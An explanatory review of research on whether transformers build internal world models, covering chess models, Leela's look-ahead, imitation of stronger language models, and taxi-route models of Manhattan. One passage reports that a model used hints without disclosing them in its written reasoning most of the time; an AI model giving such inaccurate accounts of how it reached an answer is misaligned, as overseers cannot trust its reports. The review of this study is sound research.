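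The models trained to spread probability over all legal moves failed in another way. In ordinary games, 99.98 percent of the moves made by the model trained on Lichess games were legal, yet an opponent that moved at random beat it 91 percent of the time. Many of these failures came soon after the game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training game. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models don't use an abstract representation of the board that works for games of any length. That conclusion is fair for long games, but the models might still represent the board accurately before move 150.

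Balogh and Jelasity also sorted the errors by type. A model that moves a piece from an empty square, or moves its opponent's piece, has clearly lost track of the board. But the most common errors in every model included attempts to move a piece that was blocked or pinned (unable to move without exposing its king), and mistakes such as castling illegally or jumping over a piece. These could result from losing track of the board or from a poor grasp of the rules.

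### Does the model use the board that a probe finds?

Karvonen's edits suggest that a chess model uses its internal board to choose moves, but Balogh and Jelasity argue that the boards their probes found had little effect on most of their models' predictions.

They built a second adversary that chose whichever move made the probe's board most inaccurate. It confused the probe, but it won fewer games than the first adversary did against every model. It still won more than half of its games against each model trained on random games, but only about 6 percent against the Lichess model. An opponent that moved at random won 11 percent against the Lichess model. Training a probe together with the model raised the probe's accuracy from 97 percent to almost 100 percent of squares, but the model's rate of legal moves stayed at about 99.8 percent.

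They then checked whether the illegal moves that this second adversary provoked were also illegal on the board that the probe had read from the model's activations. For the Lichess model, 81 percent were, and this rose to 98 percent when the probe and model were trained together. In most cases, then, the model made an illegal move even though its activations contained enough information to rule it out.

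Their last piece of evidence compares two gradients. A gradient shows which small change to the activations would increase an error fastest. Balogh and Jelasity calculated one for the error in the probe's board and another for the error in the model's next-token prediction, then measured the cosine distance between them:

distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two gradients).

A distance of 0 means the gradients point the same way, and 1 means they are at right angles. The average distance was between 0.966 and 1.000 for all 24 models, so a small change to the activations that makes the probe's board more accurate has almost no effect on the accuracy of the next prediction.

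But Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. After that layer, the model only converts its activations into next-token probabilities. If it used the board to choose a move, it did so earlier, and whatever the probe finds in the last layer may be left over. The choice of layer mattered a lot when Karvonen repeated his deletion test on the 8-layer model, editing one layer at a time. Without an edit, 41.0 percent of the model's moves were legal on the board with the piece removed.

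| Layer edited | Legal moves on the edited board |
|---|---|
| First | 7.7% |
| Second | 23.0% |
| Third | 47.6% |
| Fourth | 73.4% |
| Fifth | 85.5% |
| Sixth | 77.2% |
| Seventh | 56.8% |
| Eighth (last) | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer worked well, while editing the last layer was hardly better than doing nothing. A researcher who had tested only the last layer would have concluded that this model doesn't use its internal representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) similarly suggests that Othello-GPT's board representation is complete in the middle layers and that the model mostly uses it there to choose a move.

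Karvonen's models were smaller than Balogh and Jelasity's and read games one character at a time, but neither difference seems to explain the disagreement. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer transformer of the same design as Balogh and Jelasity's main models, using a similar notation and 94 million Lichess games. Their edits with linear probes succeeded 88 percent of the time. They also found that the model's activations depended on the current position rather than the moves that led to it, as in a predictor that groups equivalent histories together.

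The gradients and the limited success of the attack on the probe are therefore weak evidence against a board that the model uses in its middle layers. The illegal moves are harder to reconcile with such a board. If the last layer still contains an accurate board, the model probably computed it earlier and chose an illegal move anyway. It might have followed a shortcut that usually gives the right answer, as Othello-GPT sometimes does late in a game, or it might have misapplied a rule. Researchers could narrow down the cause by reading the middle layers just before an adversary induces an illegal move, to see whether the model has lost track of the position or has the correct board and fails to use it.

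### Giving the model the board

Another way to separate these failures is to give the model the current position, so it doesn't have to keep track of anything. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions, each paired with the move Stockfish judged best. The input gave the location of every piece, whose turn it was and which castling moves were still available, but nothing forced the model to choose a legal move.

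Before training, the researchers removed every position that could arise only if a pawn had reached the last rank and become another piece, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the model on some of those positions and on others even further from its training data, including positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The strangest boards had two kings, two to four white rooks and as many as fifteen white knights. The table shows how often the model's move was legal, how often it was Stockfish's first choice, and how often it was among Stockfish's top ten.

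| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with extra promoted pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Games with extra promoted pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards crowded with knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

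The 90.2 percent is strong evidence that the model learned how pieces move, rather than which moves go with familiar positions. It chose from 1,968 possible moves, only a few percent of which are legal on a typical board, even a crowded one. No training position had more than two white knights, so the model had to apply what it had learned about knights to new combinations.

The model still hadn't fully learned the rules. In the unfamiliar puzzles, all four of its illegal moves involved pinned pieces, although it handled pins correctly on the other 338 boards that had them. The errors in Chess960 are more surprising, because no piece is pinned and no king is in check at the start of a game. A person who knew the rules and could see the board could easily find a legal move, but the model's first move was illegal in 34 of 959 starting positions.

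This seems more encouraging than Balogh and Jelasity's result, but the tasks differed. Balogh and Jelasity's models had to reconstruct the board from the moves before applying any rules, while Mészáros and colleagues gave their model the board. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) measured how difficult the reconstruction is by itself. They trained transformers and recurrent networks on ten million human games to output the complete state of the game after every move, including castling rights and move counters. This is easier than learning the board from next-step prediction alone, because the training data included the correct state after each move.

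On new human games, the largest models got the entire game state right between 99.95 and 99.99 percent of the time. On random games cut to the same lengths, they got it right between 96.6 and 99.0 percent of the time. On full-length random games, which last longer, the best model was right only about 80 percent of the time, and one was right 61 percent of the time. Some of those errors may be only in the move counters, since one wrong number makes the whole state wrong. But the results on games of equal length show that a model can track human games almost perfectly and still make more errors tracking unfamiliar ones. Because of such errors, a model given only the moves would be prone to choosing illegal ones even if it knew how every piece moves.

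The two studies also used different standards. Mészáros and colleagues counted errors on fixed sets of boards, while Balogh and Jelasity searched for the moves most likely to cause an error. A model can do very well on the first kind of test and fail the second. Mészáros and colleagues' model isn't sound either, because it made illegal moves in some of the unusual positions that can arise in ordinary chess. A score of 100 percent on a test of 1,000 boards also doesn't rule out rare errors in familiar positions. An adversary searching for the model's weaknesses would probably find more errors.

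### Keeping the rules without adapting the strategy

The model was much worse at choosing good moves in new positions than at choosing legal ones. It matched Stockfish's first choice 56.3 percent of the time in ordinary games, but only 22.7 percent in Chess960 and 2.0 percent on the crowded boards. Karvonen's explanation for bad play after random moves doesn't apply here, because all of this model's examples came from Stockfish and it had no weak players to imitate.

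But agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of move quality. A puzzle usually has one good move, while a starting position has several, and Stockfish's first choice may be only slightly better than its fourth. The top-ten figure for Chess960, by contrast, is easy to reach by chance. There are at most 20 legal first moves, or about 12 excluding one-square pawn moves, which both players seldom made. A random choice from those 12 would be in the top ten 83 percent of the time, so the model's 88.8 percent is not impressive.

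The model failed more clearly on the crowded boards. A board with nine knights and three rooks might have around 65 legal moves. A random legal move would match Stockfish's top move about 1.5 percent of the time and fall in its top ten about 15 percent of the time, and the model did roughly the same. White has such a large advantage on these boards that many of the model's moves may have been good enough to win, but there is no sign that the model could identify the moves Stockfish ranks highest.

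The model's first moves in Chess960 suggest that it was repeating standard openings from ordinary chess. It moved the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares (c4 or d4) in 72 percent of starting positions. Stockfish did so in only 28 percent, and varied its first move much more as the arrangement of the pieces changed.

Whole games are a better measure of playing strength. Mészáros and colleagues entered the model in tournaments against Stockfish at its five weakest settings. It scored 61 percent in ordinary chess and 36 percent in Chess960. Its opening habits can't explain the whole drop, because a strong version of Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game. Against the people and programs on Lichess, the model had almost the same rating in both games, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that human players also depend on familiar patterns and lose some of their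 strength in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for good moves the same way from any starting position.

In Horde, another variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of the pawns. The model still made legal moves 96 percent of the time, but it finished last in a tournament against five weak settings of an engine that supports the variant. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 as Black, judging by the table of results (the paper's text gives 76 for Black, which is the total for both colours).

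Mészáros and colleagues see signs of adaptation in the games the model won as Black, because it captured pieces even though there was no king to checkmate. But capturing undefended pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess, so a model that had not adapted to the new goal would do the same. A better test would be a position where the usual goal and the new one require different moves, such as one where the model must choose between capturing an undefended pawn and making a move that is good only in the variant.

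## Looking for the expert's reasoning inside chess and language models

Stockfish chooses a move by trying out many continuations and comparing where they lead. Mészáros and colleagues trained their model on positions and the moves Stockfish chose, but not on those continuations. The model could have learned to play well by doing something similar inside its layers or by choosing moves in a different way, and we can't tell which from how well it plays.

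### Learning an engine's verdicts without its search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, showed how well a network can play chess without searching. They collected positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the transformer on every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction, without considering replies.

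The table compares this model with its teacher and with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs, and a puzzle counts as solved only if the program gets every move right.

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
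| Ruoss and colleagues' largest model | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain its results on the puzzles, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

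A network can do this because the result of a search is a fact about the position, and simpler features of the position may reveal the same fact. Suppose White is to move and has a pawn on a5, three moves from promotion. The only other pieces are the two kings, and White's is too far away to help. An engine can play out the race to find out whether Black's king catches the pawn. A player who has studied endgames counts instead, because Black's king catches the pawn exactly when it is at most three steps from a8. Counting gives the same answer as searching and takes far less work, but it fails when it leaves out something that matters, such as a black pawn that blocks the king's path. A large network could contain a huge number of such rules, most of them harder to state.

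The rating of 2895 somewhat overstates the model's strength. Against other programs on Lichess it was rated only 2299, perhaps partly because people resign lost positions and programs play on. Stockfish also chose some of its moves. When the model's top five moves all looked almost certain to win, Stockfish picked among them. Ruoss and colleagues added this step because they had labelled every forced mate as a 100 percent chance of winning, so the model couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It also had no memory of its previous moves, so it could switch from one winning plan to another, sometimes until it lost the win. Better labels might have prevented some of this, but the model still had only a score for each move, without the planned sequence a player has after calculating a mate.

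The model also learned from much more information than a record of expert play contains. In tests with smaller models, one trained on Stockfish's estimates for every move solved 83.3 percent of puzzles, while one trained only on Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7 percent. A comparison on equal amounts of data largely confirmed that the gap came from having about 29 labels per position instead of one. Like the second model's training data, records of human games show only the chosen move, not what the player thought of the others.

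### A future move inside Leela

A transformer run without a separate search algorithm might still carry out a short search in its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) looks for this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that normally combines a neural network with search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the search and studied the network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. Each square has its own activations, so researchers can test what the network stores there.

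In one of the researchers' positions, White wins by giving up a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect whether it plays the knight move.

They tested this with activation patching, in which activations from one run of a network replace the corresponding activations in another. First, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece. They looked for changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original board, swapped in the activations from the changed board for one square at one layer, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move:

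log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that Leela gives the move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which is enough to take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Leaving aside the changed square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive other square in each position lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

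The researchers also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Blocking this connection, one number among about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent when applied to the same network with random weights.

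Another experiment makes it less likely that the network marks h4 just because it memorised this type of sacrifice, without calculating anything. Leela has heads that follow the moves of a particular piece. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. The network therefore seems to work out what a piece would attack from a square it hasn't reached yet.

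These results come from positions where look-ahead was especially likely. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela could solve but a weaker version of it couldn't. In 83 percent of the puzzles they kept, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that has just moved, compared with 47 percent before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other 17 percent. The researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines of play, as a search would.

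Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up this last question. In 609 puzzles with more than one promising line, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was near the limit of what a probe could read. But the mechanism depended heavily on the pattern of moves. The head that Jenner and colleagues found was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less important when all three moves went to different squares. The opponent's replies, when they went to squares of their own, never had a significant direct effect. An engine's search depends on those replies at every step, so whatever Leela does is at most a partial version of it. (Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may simply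 be obvious in such puzzles.)

A case from a newer Leela network is harder to reconcile with search. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's computation into small features and traced which ones led to each candidate move. The features behind different candidates worked largely in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, which even a search one move deep would have found. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture, apparently because it overrated the defensive role of one of White's pawns.

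### Right moves that later layers reject

A network can also find the right move and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. They selected puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, except that an earlier layer had to find the solution and Leela's final answer had to be wrong. This gave 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. Both groups showed the same signs of look-ahead, though the signs were somewhat weaker in the puzzles Leela got wrong.

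In most of these failures, Leela replaced a check or a capture with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play in Leela's later layers. To test this, they edited the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7 percent of the missed solutions.

The edit may have done more than uncover solutions the network had already found. In a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34.4 percent of those that Leela had not solved at any layer. Some of the improvement must have come from bolder play, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. In whole games, the network's tournament rating was 1670 without the last layer and 2268 with it.

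Sandmann and colleagues also found that Leela's training wouldn't have favoured the safe moves in these puzzles, because the search that generates its training targets put an average of 93.1 percent of its weight on the right move. Playing safe is more likely a habit that works in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it fails. This matters for the argument that accurate prediction forces a model to reason, because the same training produced both look-ahead and habits that sometimes override it.

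### Models that predict people

All of this is only indirect evidence about imitating people. Jenner and colleagues note that their version of Leela learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version. Each target summarized many continuations, so looking ahead directly helped the model predict it. Looking ahead is a less reliable way to predict people, because they miss winning moves.

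In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games to predict each move, how long the player would think about it, and who would win. Thinking time provides evidence of how a player chose a move that the list of moves lacks, and a model that predicts it well has learned which positions people find difficult. The researchers then added an explicit search to Allie and made it longer where they expected a person to think longer. The search helped Allie play evenly with opponents rated 2500, but it barely improved its predictions, which matched people's moves 55.7 percent of the time without the search and 55.9 percent with it.

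In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) raised this figure to 57.1 percent with Maia-3, a model that doesn't search and has fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters. They credit an attention mechanism that adapts to the geometry of the board, though Maia-3 also learned from more recent games. Predicting people better therefore didn't require explicit search, but Maia-3 might still look ahead inside its layers, as Leela does.

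Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a smaller version of Maia-3 with eight layers. The model takes the players' ratings as an input, so Litman could raise the skill it was predicting without changing anything else. He removed each attention head in turn, recorded how much this changed the score of a given move, and calculated the average depth of the computation:

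average depth = Σ (layer × effect of removing its heads) / Σ (effect of removing heads).

As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved deeper by 0.88 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and by a little over half a layer for similar forks by other pieces. Later layers don't correspond to later moves, so this shift doesn't by itself show that the model plans further ahead, as people do when they improve. If the shift reflected longer calculation, it should be larger for a mate in three than for a mate in one. The extra shift, compared with the model's best alternative move, was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, and these estimates overlap within their margins of error. The average also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders. One head that became more important for knight forks attends to squares a knight's move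 apart, which suggests more precise pattern recognition.

### How a model can outplay the players it imitates

A model can play better than everyone in its training data by combining their choices, without understanding anything they didn't. Suppose three players, Ann, Ben and Cora, face the same three positions, and each makes one mistake.

| Position | Ann | Ben | Cora | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
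| First | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Second | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Third | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

Each player is right two thirds of the time, but the majority is always right. A model trained on their moves would give the right move a probability of two thirds in each position. It would play as well as Ann, Ben or Cora if it sampled from these probabilities, and better than all of them if it always chose the most probable move.

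The right move doesn't even need a majority. Suppose 40 percent of players find it, and the rest split evenly among three mistakes. Programmers control how strongly a model favours its top choice with a setting called the temperature, T, which turns each probability p into a new one:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of the same quantity over all moves).

At T = 1, the model plays the right move 40 percent of the time, as often as the players do. At T = 0.25, it does so 84 percent of the time, and the rate approaches 100 percent as T approaches 0.

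Voting helps only if the players' mistakes differ. If a position contains a trap that fools 60 percent of players, a model that always picks the most popular move makes the same mistake every time and does worse than the average player. This calculation doesn't depend on why anyone chose a move. For positions in the model's training data, a table of move frequencies would be enough. In a new position, the model has to predict what most players would do, which may require a good representation of the board, but it doesn't have to reproduce any player's reasoning.

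Edwin Zhang and colleagues called this effect transcendence in a 2024 paper of that name. They trained models on Lichess games between players below a chosen rating. At low temperatures, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played above those levels. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that level, which the researchers linked to less variety in its data. These results fit the voting explanation, because lowering the temperature adds no knowledge to a model.

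Abreu and colleagues (2025) later identified other ways a model can outperform the people in its data. As Mészáros and colleagues summarise it, a model can average out individual errors and also combine different experts' strengths into new strategies, such as playing openings like one specialist and endgames like another. Handling a position that requires both kinds of knowledge at once would be more impressive, because there might be no single expert to copy. Even then, we would have to look inside the model or change the task to find out whether it combined the experts' reasons or only their habits.

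### Copying a stronger language model

Language models can imitate both people and other language models. In 2023, many developers tried to match ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller, open models on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed that imitation closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style much more than its ability.

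This is like learning a chess player's moves without learning why they work, but it doesn't establish a limit on imitation. The models were small, and starting with a better model helped much more than adding imitation data. Training on data aimed at a particular task also worked fairly well. Most of the imitation data consisted of finished answers, with little of the work that might have led to them.

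Later developers trained models to imitate long written solutions, including false starts and corrections. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had learned to write such solutions through reinforcement learning. It then trained smaller models to predict about 800,000 examples of R1's output and other selected answers. This simple next-step prediction transferred a great deal of ability. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same starting model.

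It is less clear what the smaller models learned from the solutions. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Dacheng Li and colleagues varied the training examples. Training on solutions with wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points compared with training on correct ones, while deleting or shuffling the steps lowered it much more. The model could probably already do most of the mathematics and learned from the examples how to organise a long attempt.

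A written solution may also leave out what led to the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on questions with hints added. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A model trained on such text would learn to write the explanation, which might not describe how the teacher reached its answer.

### Inferring thoughts that nobody wrote down

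Most human text has no written reasoning for a model to copy. In some recent methods, the model tries to fill it in during training. Suppose someone writes, "The bill was $84 for seven people, so we each paid $12." The division isn't in the text, but a model could write "84 divided by 7 is 12" to itself before predicting the last number.

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), Ruan and colleagues had a stronger language model write the thoughts that might lie behind passages of mathematical text, then trained a model with about a billion parameters on the passages and thoughts together. The trained model solved 25.4 percent of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 5.7 percent after training on the same amount of the original text. Some of that gain could have come from the stronger model's knowledge. In another experiment, they gave the smaller model some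 initial examples from the stronger one, then had it generate its own thoughts, favoured those that made the passages more probable, and trained it on the results. It improved over at least three rounds.

Researchers at NVIDIA turned the same idea into a reward in *RLP* (2025). Before predicting a token, the model writes a thought, and its reward is

log p(token | text so far, thought) − log p(token | text so far).

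If the model gives "12" a probability of one eighth without the thought and almost 1 with it, the reward is about 3 bits. No one has to check whether the thought is true, because the reward is calculated from the original text. The method raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 42.8 to 61.3 percent.

These gains suggest that ordinary prediction doesn't extract all the reasoning behind a text, at least for models of this size and with this much data, but they don't show that it extracts none. Writing a thought gives a model more computing steps before it outputs a token, so it can use knowledge it already had but couldn't apply in one pass. Extra practice at writing out solutions could also raise test scores by itself.

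The thoughts may not be the author's, either. Dividing 84 by 7 makes "12" more probable, but so does remembering that seven twelves are 84, or noticing that twelve people at $7 each would pay the same total. All three could earn the same reward. We can't tell from the text alone which one its author had, just as we can't fully infer a chess player's goals from her moves. The reward favours reasoning that leads to the same words, which is useful even if the author reasoned differently.

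### Sutskever's later remarks and the effect of rewards

In his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever was much more reserved about what training achieves than he had been in 2023. He found it hard to reconcile how well models do on difficult tests with how little they seem to affect the economy. As an example, he described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

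Sutskever compared current models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every technique, but may do less well in a later career than a talented student who practised for 100. He also said that a teenager knows far less than a pretrained model but somehow knows it more deeply. When Patel asked about scale, he said he didn't believe increasing it a hundredfold would transform everything.

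These remarks don't retract his earlier claim, which was about what a model would have to understand to predict text well enough. He might say that current models don't predict it well enough. He also put some of the blame on reinforcement learning. He suggested that when companies build new training tasks, they inadvertently take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on. This could produce high scores that don't carry over to ordinary work, even if pretraining had taught the models a lot about the world.

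For the same reason, we can't use the abilities of the leading models of 2026 to determine what a model learns from prediction. A model rewarded for success can discover a method that no expert wrote down. Sutskever repeated claims, which he attributed to posts on Twitter, that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If a model trained both ways proves a new theorem, we can't tell from the proof how much came from predicting mathematicians and how much from being rewarded for correct answers.

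Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning is one way to separate what it gained from that training from what it gained in pretraining. Yue and colleagues did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when both had many attempts, up to hundreds. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mainly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. This supports the view that pretraining supplies much of the ability, but one success in hundreds of attempts is weak evidence that a model understands a problem, and the result covers only the training methods they tested.

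Even before reinforcement learning, the model may have learned to predict more than people. Recent training data can include solutions written by earlier models that had learned from rewards, as the data for DeepSeek's smaller models did. A cleaner experiment would train a large model only on text that people wrote, without rewards, and test it on problems where the experts' reasoning and a good heuristic lead to different answers.

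## Changing the task for models of taxi routes and planetary orbits

Researchers can use taxi routes and planetary orbits to test whether a model has real knowledge or only a heuristic, because they can compare the model with the true street map or law of gravity. They can train the model to predict routes or orbits and then change the task, for example by forcing a taxi off its route or asking for the force on a planet instead of its next position.

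### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi records and used a program to generate routes between them. Each training sequence lists the origin, the destination and then the compass direction of every move, such as N or SW. It omits the intersections along the way, so a model has to infer the taxi's position from its moves, much as Othello-GPT had to infer the state of the board.

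The best taxi model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 91 million random walks through the streets, each ending at its destination. Models trained on shortest routes did worse on most of the tests. The best model's top choice was a legal move almost every time. This is harder than making legal moves in cumulative Connect-4, because an intersection has only about two exits on average, so a random choice among the eight compass directions would be legal about 27 percent of the time.

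| Test of the random-walk model | Score |
|---|---|
| Top choice is a legal move | nearly 100% |
| Linear probe reads the current intersection | 99% |
| Distinction: share of true differences the model finds | 100% |
| Distinction: share of the model's differences that are real | 99% |
| Compression | 50% |

The model almost always told different situations apart. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it allowed the same continuations after both only about half the time. (A move counts as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1 percent.)

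To see what the errors looked like, Vafa and colleagues had the model generate routes between 6,400 pairs of points and drew a map from them. Their drawing program kept every intersection in its true place and added a false street only when a route required one. The map still contained impossible streets, including some that passed over others and one that ran east although the model's directions had it heading northwest. The researchers then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model hadn't simply learned the right map and made a few mistakes.

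They also tested detours by replacing some of the model's moves with other legal ones. They always left a way to reach the destination, so a program with the true map would have succeeded every time. When random moves replaced half of the model's choices, 97 percent of its routes were still valid. When random moves replaced three quarters, 74 percent were valid, and this fell to 51 percent when each replacement was the legal move the model ranked lowest.

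Language models of the time showed a similar gap on a logic puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 gave the right answer whenever the clues determined who sat where. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often allowed different further clues after one set than after the other, and its compression score was only 21 percent.

### The map inside the model

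The taxi model's bad routes could have come from a bad map or from errors in tracking its position on a good one. Even a driver with a perfect map will try to turn into streets that don't exist if she is wrong about where she is. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same random-walk model to find out which problem it had.

They averaged the model's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average. This gave each intersection a direction, a list of 1,600 numbers that indicates that the taxi is there. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections by checking which intersection's direction best matched the activations in the 18th of 48 layers. Vafa and colleagues' probe had already read the position well, so the important question was whether the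 model used the position.

Suppose the destination is one move east of intersection X and one move south of intersection T. With the taxi at X, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for X from the activations h and added the direction for T:

h′ = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X.

If the model uses this representation, it should now go south instead of east. In 200 such scenes, the edited model made the right move for T 93 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent without the edit and 8 percent when the edit used random intersections. Across the whole map, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94 percent of the intersections that could be tested.

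A map must also show how streets connect intersections. From an intersection's activations, the researchers could recover its exact set of legal moves in 99.4 percent of cases, but those moves don't show where each street leads. They therefore inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6 percent of the streets they tested. Linear probes predicted the next intersection with 89.2 percent accuracy, even from intersections left out of the probes' training. The evidence is therefore very strong for the intersections and their exits, and somewhat weaker for the connections between intersections. Some of the shortfall may come from the insertion test itself, because a smaller model that navigated better did much worse on it.

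The model also had a representation of the destination's direction, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they removed it, the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94 to 23 percent. A test that counts only legal moves would miss this loss, because more than 99 percent of moves were still legal.

### How a good map leads to bad routes

The model's directions for more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. Strengthening the signal for one intersection therefore also strengthens the signals for others. This does little harm as long as the true position has the strongest signal. When that signal weakens, a wrong intersection can have a stronger one, and the model may choose a move that is legal there but not at the true position.

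This happened mostly on long rides. Training routes typically began about nine moves from their destination, compared with 32 moves between the points used for the reconstructed map. The signal was especially weak once the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 0.1 percent of the training distribution and 5.4 percent of the test rides, but they accounted for 57.4 percent of the rides that left the street network. A taxi was therefore about 24 times as likely to leave the network from one of these positions as from any other.

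This pattern also weakens the argument from the corrupted map. Vafa and colleagues placed their artificial errors at random, so the comparison rules out random mistakes as the explanation, but not the possibility that the model gets lost on long trips.

Overlap doesn't explain every failure. In 29 percent of the illegal moves, the true signal was so weak that the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the right one. In another 16 percent, a signal that promotes ending the ride was also active.

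The overlap has a benefit because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. When the model confuses two of them, its next move is often still legal, and it can then use its record of earlier positions to work out where it is.

To test whether losing its place caused the failures, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true position after every move.

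| Test | Original model | With the position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Test rides with only legal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Adversarial detour rides that succeed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 52.4% | 69.1% |

The edit prevented about two thirds of the failures on the test rides, but only a quarter of those on detours. The model may have other problems on detours besides losing track of its location, although a better edit might have prevented more failures.

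These results show that, at least for the random-walk model, impossible routes don't imply an incoherent internal map. But the findings about its behaviour stand. The model still makes illegal moves, so it hasn't recovered the map by the Myhill-Nerode standard. The edit shows that the model can use its map when given the taxi's true position, but someone outside the model has to supply that position.

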